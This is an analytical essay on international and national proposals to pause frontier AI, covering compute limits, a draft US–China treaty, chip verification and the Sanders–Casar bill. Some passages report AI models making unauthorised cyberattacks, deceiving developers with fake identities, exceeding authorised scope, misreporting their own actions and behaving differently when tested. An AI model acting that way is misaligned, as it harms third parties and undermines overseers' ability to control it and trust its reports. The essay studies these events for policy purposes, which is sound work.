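Any fixed limit becomes less strict as algorithms improve, so Miotti and Wasil wanted the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler have suggested revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. If efficiency doubled every year, a limit of 10²⁵ would have to fall to 5 × 10²⁴ after one year to stay equally strict, and the 70-billion-parameter model would then be illegal. Within four years the limit would be about 6 × 10²³, and a company that had bought chips in good faith might no longer be able to use them as planned.

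Experts also disagree about which computation to count. The rule of thumb covers only next-token prediction, or pre-training. Companies now also use a lot of computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to favor what scored well. If the law counted only pre-training, a company could stop pre-training at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then use ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning. It could also let the finished model reason for longer before answering, which often improves results and adds nothing to the training total.

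For models that use only part of the network on each token, the formula should count only the parameters active at one time. A model with 1.2 trillion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, would need only 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. It would fall below PauseAI's limit on FLOP but exceed its limit on parameters. Several other drafters have left parameters out, arguing that they rise and fall with training compute and are harder to monitor. PauseAI was right to keep both limits, because total parameters track training compute much less closely in models of this kind.

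FLOP counts also don't reflect the quality of the training data, which has no standard measure. The link between computation and ability is also only an observed regularity that could weaken. A compute limit therefore works best as what Heim and Koessler call an initial filter, which identifies models that people then need to examine.

### Limits on hardware, research and use

Governments could avoid some of these difficulties by controlling hardware directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop dangerous training runs by restricting access to computing power. PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma, is a co-author.

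Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes an even blunter plan. The United States and China would limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each could build, on the theory that recursive self-improvement requires an enormous amount of new capacity. Officials could check compliance by counting power stations, without asking what anyone is computing. But the limit would restrict computing for hospitals and chatbots as well as frontier training, and companies could still use every chip they already had. If better software alone could set off runaway progress, a limit on new data centres would come too late.

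Restricting research would address that danger more directly, and Scher and colleagues include it in their draft agreement. PauseAI treats limits on publishing efficient algorithms as a longer-term policy, for a time when someone might train a superintelligence on consumer hardware. In 2024 and 2025 it proposed suppressing algorithms by the same means as illegal pornography, but in its 2026 text it cites limits on dangerous research in biosecurity. The new comparison is better, since biologists have some experience of withholding dangerous findings while continuing to work. However, an efficient algorithm is also useful for harmless models, so withholding it sacrifices more benefits than withholding a recipe for a pathogen.

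Stop AI goes furthest by proposing to restrict use as well. A government could easily close OpenAI's service, but it would be very hard to delete models that people have already downloaded, many of which are now more capable than GPT-4.

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence statement avoids such questions by calling for a ban on an outcome, superintelligence. Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Such a varied group would probably not have agreed on a specific compute threshold in FLOP. But nobody can say in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so an enforceable law would have to restrict something measurable instead, and the coalition might break up over what to choose.

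### Whom to bind first

In a 2024 text, PauseAI urged individual countries to act immediately, especially the United States, and even California, where most of the leading companies are based. It added that they could not be expected to sustain a long pause alone. Da Rui and Fournes now say that a unilateral pause is not a long-term solution.

AI companies have used the same reasoning. In June 2026, Anthropic said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but that if one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). The headline overstated the request, which was for the world to have the option of slowing down. In July, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies asked their government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace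 the frontier of automated AI development". The economics blog Noahpinion quoted the statement and asked what "pacing" meant. Experts told Fortune (2026) that companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would apply to all of them at once.

In September, Amodei proposed starting with one company and then bringing in others. Anthropic committed to admitting a team of outside evaluators with access like an employee's, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. By November, Amodei had reported that evaluators had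 started work at Anthropic and had outlined legislation that would require all frontier companies to assess risks and submit to audits.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a historian of technology politics, objects to letting the industry police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a $30 trillion market. A company in that position gains if everyone slows down together. That is a reason to distrust Anthropic's choice of speed, but a much weaker reason to reject inspectors, who would make its conduct easier to check. The weakness of Amodei's first step is that the evaluators can report a dangerous training run but have no power to stop it.

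Amodei has also written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. This amounts to a conditional pause, but Anthropic alone would decide whether the condition was met, and it has not said what evidence it would require.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends considering national rules before an international agreement. It defines pacing as controlling when companies in a given jurisdiction develop AIs above a specified level of capability, and argues that American rules would slow China too, because American companies would have less capable models. National rules would also give officials practice in measuring how capable AIs are. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this reverses the order in its Plan A, where the United States and China reach an agreement before the United States regulates seriously at home.

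### Waiting for a danger sign

Drafters of a conditional pause need to specify what counts as a danger sign. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes an early version of such a pause. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and tell the others, who would pause related work too. All would resume once they had suitable precautions in place.

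Alaga and Schuett described four ways to organise pauses. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or promise one another to pause. A single auditor could test models from several developers, who would all pause if any model failed. Or the law could require tests and pauses. The main legal obstacle to agreements between companies was antitrust law, which forbids competitors from restricting output together. That obstacle remains, and Amodei says some of the coordination he wants is legally challenging and will need government support.

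The Existential Risk Observatory's proposed treaty would move the decision from companies to governments. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* includes loss of control among those risks.

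Countries may find such a treaty easier to sign than an immediate pause. It requires little of them until the institutes act, and a government that considers AI safe expects never to have to stop. But the leading country would then have to stop just as its technology had become most powerful. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that states will not restrain a technology they increasingly associate with survival and military advantage. This objection also applies to an immediate pause, and the treaty at least lets governments set up inspections and agree on rules before the crisis. The risk that the leading country would refuse to stop is still serious, and a treaty would need penalties that a government would fear even when it was ahead.

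The treaty also depends on tests that can detect danger in time. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are immature. Small changes to a question's wording can greatly alter a model's score, and no one can anticipate every way AI might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot certify a system as safe.

The researcher Luca Righetti points out that even a clear test result may not tell officials what to do. A model that cannot answer hard questions about biology probably cannot help a novice make a bioweapon, but one that can answer them might not help either, because the novice also needs equipment and practical skill. Righetti suggests first working out what evidence would convince policymakers, then designing tests to produce it. In a randomised trial, for example, some non-experts would attempt a laboratory task with the model's help and others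 without it. This would be much more persuasive than an exam, but it could take months, while the company kept training its models.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had already released, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). But it also attacked targets that it had described as real, which suggests that the attacks were not all play-acting. A model that can recognise a test could also behave better during one than it would in real use.

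### How OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is an example of a company setting its own conditions for pausing and restarting work. By its own account, OpenAI stopped certain frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident in July while it improved isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the forthcoming model had "critical" hacking abilities, so it expanded its tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI also began requiring models to pass alignment tests before employees could use them.

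In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company paused training of its latest models hours later, for the second time in three months. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

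On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised, and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

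OpenAI deserves credit for this. The announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson considers the suspicion that it was a publicity stunt and notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

But shelving a model is different from pausing development. OpenAI withheld one product and said it would keep using the same base model to build later versions of GPT-6. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months later. No other company had to slow down, whereas under the shared-auditor version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a failed test would have stopped OpenAI's competitors as well. Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own account of what it did next.

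Withholding a release also doesn't prevent harm from a model's use inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI's internal testing, and a company can use an unreleased model to do AI research. Advocates who fear recursive self-improvement therefore need limits on training and internal use. OpenAI's temporary halts to training came closer to such limits, but OpenAI decided when to start and end them.

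### When could a pause end?

The 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause. A fixed term is easy to check and companies can plan around it, but it ends whether or not researchers have learned anything. Almost everyone has since preferred that a pause end when a condition is met, usually some form of proof that AI is safe.

Such proof is hard to define because safety depends on the situation. A chatbot that is safe for answering questions may be dangerous once it has a bank account and a thousand copies of itself. Testing also provides limited assurance. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about once in a thousand times. An agent service that handled ten million tasks a day could still fail at almost 10,000 of them. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million times would take about three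 million trials without a failure, all resembling real use, with a model that could not tell it was being tested.

Testing alone will never be enough to rule out a rare catastrophe. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to give affirmative evidence of safety, as in other high-risk industries. A developer might explain why its training method produces honest models, show that researchers can detect a lie from the model's internal workings, and invite hostile experts to try to disprove both claims. This standard is sensible, but it requires a theory of how the model works that nobody yet has. Officials could also keep raising the standard indefinitely, or lower it under pressure from a company that wants to launch a product.

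PauseAI accepts that the problem of controlling such systems may have no solution, and says governments should never allow the training if so. Opponents can fairly say that the temporary measure PauseAI asks for may turn out to be permanent. Supporters can reply that no one should build systems that cannot be controlled.

The institute's condition of scientific consensus is hard to apply because someone must decide which scientists count, and many of the best informed work for the companies that want to resume development. Strong public support is easier to measure, through polls or a referendum, but the public could support a system that experts consider unsafe. Requiring both conditions would allow either group to block development from resuming.

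Some drafters would end a pause at an event that anyone can recognise. Under a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, for example, a pause would last until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a review process, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office. But a regulator can publish rules without knowing how to control a superintelligence.

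A workable exit condition would probably name who decides whether it has been met and allow only a limited next step. For example, the safety institutes could give independent teams full access to a permitted model for six months. If no team could make it deceive its overseers or escape its controls, the institutes could triple the compute limit and repeat the test with a stronger model. No one would have to declare superintelligence safe in advance, and a mistake at one level would be less likely to be fatal.

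The treaty would also have to specify what happens if the judges disagree. If the limit rises unless they vote to keep it, companies can get it raised just by creating doubt. The pause's supporters could use the same tactic to keep the limit in place if it stays unless the judges vote to raise it. The limit should stay until the judges agree to raise it, because an unnecessary limit is easier to undo than a loss of control.

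## Drafting and checking an international halt

A treaty to halt AI development needs exact rules and a way for each country that signs it to check whether the others are following them. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have made the fullest attempt to provide both. Their draft agreement of November 2025 has fifteen articles, with a commentary and historical precedents for almost all of them. They offer it as an example for negotiators to change and call many of its numbers best guesses.

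### Who would run the halt

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. They would be the first two members of its Executive Council, which would set policy, adopt the budget and amend the agreement. The council would act only by consensus, so either country could block any decision. Inspectors and engineers in a separate Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers of chips, review training runs and propose new limits. In an emergency the head of that body could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

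The agreement would have to cover TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but Taiwan's disputed status makes it hard for Taiwan to sign a treaty that China helps to lead. Scher and colleagues think an arrangement similar to the one for Taiwan's nuclear inspections could cover its chip factories. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the United States.

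### What companies could still train

The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but the rules for companies depend on the amount of training compute, measured in FLOP. Any unauthorised training run above the compute limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
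| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, and may monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The agreement counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, which closes the loophole that a limit on pre-training alone would leave. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The agreement would let people keep using those models but restrict further training of them. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the frontier because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because they expected algorithms to improve before any treaty took effect. They point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922,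 whose limits were so low that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

The middle band could cause a lot of friction. Before each run, a company would have to show foreign inspectors all its training code and data. The inspectors could not take away any storage devices, but they could remember a clever technique. Either country could also delay a rival's harmless project by withholding approval. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests a partial remedy. An AI system would review the code and tell inspectors only about possible violations. The inspectors would still need proof that the right review had taken place every time and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system.

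### Why the limit is sixteen chips

The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites follows from those training limits. An H100 can carry out about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, a coarse number format that roughly doubles its usual speed. If the chips achieve half of that in practice, a cluster of 16 manages

16 × 10¹⁵ = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second

The time it needs to reach each training limit is therefore

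10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years

So the owner of the largest legal private cluster could cross the lower threshold in a week, and governments could not enforce that threshold by controlling hardware alone. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless. A prohibited run on the same cluster would take two years, too long to be practical for most people. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given three months before the draft appeared, Scher (2025) put the limit on private clusters at eight H100s. An eight-H100 limit would double both times, and the technical body could return to it.

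Larger clusters are much faster, so inspectors would register them first.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registering all larger clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | End of year 2 |

This order makes sense because a few very large sites hold most of the world's AI chips. But the treaty text gives countries only 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, while the appendix on finding chips allows two years to find the smallest ones. The longer period is more realistic, but an unregistered cluster of 50 chips could complete a prohibited training run in about eight months, well before the two years are up.

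### Finding the chips that already exist

Governments would start by requiring owners to report their clusters. They would check the reports against electricity use and manufacturers' sales records, and interview the people who build and maintain data centres. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. To encourage this, a government could offer cheap electricity or buy the chips, including broken ones that someone might otherwise repair.

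Neither China nor the United States would simply trust the other to do all this at home, so foreign inspectors would check samples of the sales records, accompany major chip transfers and visit sites with unusually high power use.

Scher and colleagues argue that old chips matter even if new ones soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unwatched chips, not their share of the total. They estimate that smugglers alone have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

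Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined eight proposals for enforcing an AI agreement, including this one. They found that the proposals focus more on monitoring declared chips than on finding hidden ones, where enforcement is likely to fail first. Public records cover about 20.2 million AI chips and link 15.7 million of them to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

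Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. A site of that size could complete a prohibited training run in little more than a day, and it is about 600 times as large as the biggest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored. Between those two sizes, the agreement would depend mainly on paper records and whistleblowers. The estimate comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better, though a government trying to hide a site would make their job harder. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could completely rule out a secret cluster of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

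### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to control because few factories can make them. TSMC produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors and probably makes most AI chips in only two or three plants. Three companies make the fast memory those chips need. Inspectors would record each chip when it was made and follow it through testing and packaging to a registered site. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. A factory would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track its output.

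Normally, members could buy chips from one another and sellers would have to refuse everyone else, which gives countries a reason to join. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this part of the system to remain effective for some years, because a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today. But China has a growing chip industry, so foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese plants as well as TSMC's.

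*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a register that tracks each chip from manufacture to destruction with the accounts that countries keep of nuclear material. To keep such a register accurate, inspectors need to know that a chip is where its owner says it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check this remotely by timing a chip's replies to trusted servers. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond cannot be more than 100 kilometres from the server. The United States could use the method now to enforce its export controls, which would test it before a treaty depended on it.

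### Telling training from ordinary use

After inspectors locate the chips, they have to find out how the chips are being used. The draft allows inference, the running of finished models, but prohibits large training runs. The two leave different traces because training requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange data to combine their adjustments to the model, while chips that answer users' questions can work in small groups that barely communicate with each other. If inspectors put slow connections between the groups, inference can continue but a large training run becomes very inefficient.

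Inspectors could also measure power use and install tamper-proof cameras. Operators could be made to declare every job their chips perform, so that inspectors could rerun a random sample elsewhere. If an operator lied about 5 per cent of its jobs, rerunning 60 jobs chosen at random would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one lie. If none of these methods gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

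Chips may eventually do some of this monitoring themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* covers designs in which a second processor, sealed in the same tamper-proof case, counts the AI chip's operations. Scher and colleagues think such designs need two to five more years of development, and they want inspectors on site until then. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence from the data that enters and leaves a cluster, so that rivals would not have to agree on a processor they both trust. This method would help monitor declared clusters but can't reveal undeclared ones.

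Slow connections are a weaker safeguard if developers can spread a training run across many sites. Rahman (2026) concluded in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the 16-chip limit would not prevent this by itself, and proposed stricter registration. The draft already counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, and it restricts research on decentralised training. Both rules are sensible, but a research ban cannot withdraw methods that are already public.

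A more serious problem has emerged since the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues called their plan "technically sufficient" if governments adopted it at once, but they assumed that existing models could not do much to advance AI research. AI systems now do a growing share of that research, so preventing new training runs is no longer enough. A model that has already been trained could design better algorithms, and inspectors would therefore need to know what models are being used for as well as whether they are being trained.

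Scher's 2026 paper suggests that software could scan everything that goes into and comes out of a model for signs of forbidden research, or that chips could run only models that inspectors had approved. Users could disguise their requests from the scanner, and many people would object to having everything they typed to a chatbot scanned. Neither method is much use unless nearly all the relevant chips are monitored.

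### Surprise inspections and informants

A country that suspected its rival of hiding a data centre could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval, and foreign officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

The draft treaty's flaw is that its council must approve each inspection by consensus. Read literally, this lets China veto inspections of Chinese sites and the United States veto inspections of American ones, which are the inspections that matter most. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory and the host has no right to refuse, although no country has ever used this power. Negotiators could fix the draft by barring countries from voting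 on inspections of their own sites, but this might be the hardest provision in the treaty to get both governments to accept.

Even with the veto, each country could keep spying on the other. Like several treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, the draft includes a promise not to interfere with satellites and other remote surveillance. It would also cancel any contract that stopped employees from reporting a violation, and offer asylum to informants and their families. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the best means of discovering secret projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the American securities regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

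A secret AI project would need researchers, technicians and builders, and some of them might fear what they were making and speak up. But an engineer in a Chinese military laboratory would take a far greater risk by doing so than an American bank employee does. American negotiators will know that if informants are the main safeguard against hidden data centres, the United States will be easier to check than China.

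### What better algorithms do to the limits

The draft's limits would also weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After two years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore achieve what once took

3² × 10²⁴ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or almost 10²⁵. To keep the same abilities out of reach, the coalition would have to cut both limits to a ninth, which means about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP for training and fewer than two H100s for an unmonitored cluster. A year later, a single H100 would be too many. This is faster than the yearly doubling in the earlier examples, and progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to about a seventh, which is nearly two years' progress in a single invention.

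To slow this progress, the draft would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose models, methods of training outside monitored sites, and improvements to AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

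Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold gain in efficiency, which now takes about two years, would take about 21 even at 10 per cent. The limits would then last far longer, but proportional slowing is an optimistic assumption because AI systems could replace some of the researchers who left.

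Checking compliance would be hard. Scher's paper lists 28 methods, including interviews with researchers, auditors inside companies and software that monitors employees' computers. Checking is easier because few people can do the research. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. But experiments can be small. Researchers developed about half of the new algorithms in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, a cluster too small to require registration under the draft. Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting research at later stages, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale, and a researcher who wanted to test one on a large monitored cluster would have to reveal it.

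Governments have restricted research before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if they have never worked for the government. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. A gentler precedent dates from 1994, when the International Science and Technology Center began funding peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Paying AI researchers to change fields would be expensive, but it would give them less reason to join a secret project.

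Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The danger depends heavily on the method. A confidential line for informants gives the state little power over anyone, but inspectors who read researchers' files could easily start looking for dissidents. Scher also lists lie detectors, although the scientific evidence doesn't show that they screen people reliably. Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries. That oversight might restrain an overzealous agency, but it would do little to protect a researcher whose own government wanted to use the treaty as an excuse for repression.

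### Punishing violations and leaving the agreement

A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then impose extra monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. If all other measures failed, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not keep any territory. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

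Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The promise not to retaliate also binds only members, so a country that had never joined could still retaliate.

The veto is also a problem here, because a member would decide for itself whether it had credible evidence, and the council would review the attack only afterwards. If the United States or China bombed a harmless data centre, it could veto its own censure. Barring the attacker from voting in the review would have no downside and might make smaller countries less afraid to join.

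The agreement would have no end date, though members would review it every three years. A country could leave after 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During those months it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, and the others could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. No earlier arms treaty requires so much of a departing member. A determined government may care little about such terms, as North Korea showed when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Scher and colleagues considered switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's data centres, but left them out of the text.

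*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) draws instead on START, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. START had a term of 15 years, provided for five-year extensions and allowed withdrawal with six months' notice. A fixed term would reassure governments that fear a permanent ban. But every country would also know when the race might restart, and would have a reason to prepare for that date.

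### How long countries would have to react

Catching a violation helps only if the other side still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause, one of them six months behind the other. If the follower secretly broke the agreement on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its original lag because it would learn less from the leader as the gap closed. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their total computing power doubles every six months. A follower that started cheating two years into the pause would catch up in less than six months.

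As that time shrinks, each country needs more monitoring to deter the other, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement not worth making at all. These durations depend on invented national payoffs, so they are not forecasts, but both are far shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

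Gan's time limit exists because computing power keeps growing. The draft would let the council cap AI chip production but would not require it to. Gan's result is a good reason to require a cap and to fund cheaper monitoring before negotiations begin.

### How far arms control is a guide

Earlier treaties show that rival governments can accept intrusive inspections.

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Draft AI halt |
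|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors check | Nuclear material, missiles and warheads | Chemicals and the plants that make them | AI chips, training runs and research |
| Declared sites | Over 700 nuclear facilities under the IAEA | 97 weapons production facilities | Every site with more than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Surprise inspections | Permitted under START | Any member can demand one | The council must agree |
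| Notice needed to leave | Six months under START | 90 days | 12 months |

The IAEA already collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and has over 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment and material, so large-scale continuous monitoring already exists. Scher and colleagues acknowledge, though, that a precedent shows governments can agree to a measure, not that the measure will work for AI.

In the 2025 talk, Scher described several ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Private companies build most advanced AI, while governments own nuclear weapons. The abilities that make an AI model useful also make it dangerous, whereas a nuclear power station is plainly different from a bomb. Far more money is also at stake in AI. The market for the ozone-damaging gases was worth about $10 billion when countries agreed to phase them out, while Nvidia alone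 was worth $4 trillion at the time of the talk. Sales and share values are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to matter.

An AI agreement has one advantage over a nuclear arms agreement. A country that builds a superintelligence it cannot control destroys itself along with its rivals, while one that secretly builds nuclear weapons gains an edge over them.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 may be the most useful precedent. It left out underground nuclear tests because the parties could not reliably detect them. An early AI treaty could likewise begin with data centres above 10,000 H100-equivalents, which satellites can find. It would miss smaller secret projects, but governments could comply with it and verify each other's compliance while inspectors learned to detect those projects.

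### Building up in stages

Scher and colleagues also describe how the United States and China might work up to the full agreement. The two countries would first issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and pay for research on verification. Next they would set up secure channels between officials, tell each other once a year about their most powerful systems and where their data centres are, and give notice of large training runs. They would then jointly test ways of monitoring chips while negotiating the limits. The world would consider the conditions for building superintelligence safely only after the full agreement took effect.

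In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which belongs to the second of these steps. They have not agreed to disclose data centres or give notice of training runs, promises that would be worth more because the other side could check them.

Gradual progress builds trust, but Scher and colleagues concede that it also gives a government that expects inspections time to hide chips. The two countries could reduce that risk by recording chip sales and factory output now, before they agree on any limit. Keeping these records would not require either country to give up any of its lead, and inspectors could work from them if the talks succeeded.

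## Restricting companies through national law and the courts

A treaty restricts companies only after each country passes laws to carry it out, but a country can pass such laws without waiting for a treaty. The broadest attempt so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and require the department's approval for later models. A British bill also seeks a ban, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

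### What the Sanders-Casar bill would ban

The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, and the first has changed since the sponsors announced it. In the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), the first definition covered any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the text they introduced, it covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

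The bill's wording sets a much higher bar than the summary's. If officials listed 1,000 mental tasks, and a model equalled people at 400 of them and beat them at another 300, the summary's wording would probably cover the model. The bill's would not, because the model beats people at fewer than half of the tasks. Officials would also have to decide whether "human" means an average adult or the best specialist. Today's models already beat the average adult at programming, mathematics and most written exams.

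The second definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It closely resembles the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty and has the same drawback: nobody can safely test whether a system meets it. Officials would need earlier warning signs. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them, and use inside a company counts as deployment.

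The first trait on the list is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. A frontier model of late 2026 arguably has it. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August, AI systems were completing 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. The list also includes getting round restrictions to hack into computers, as more than a thousand OpenAI agents did in the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

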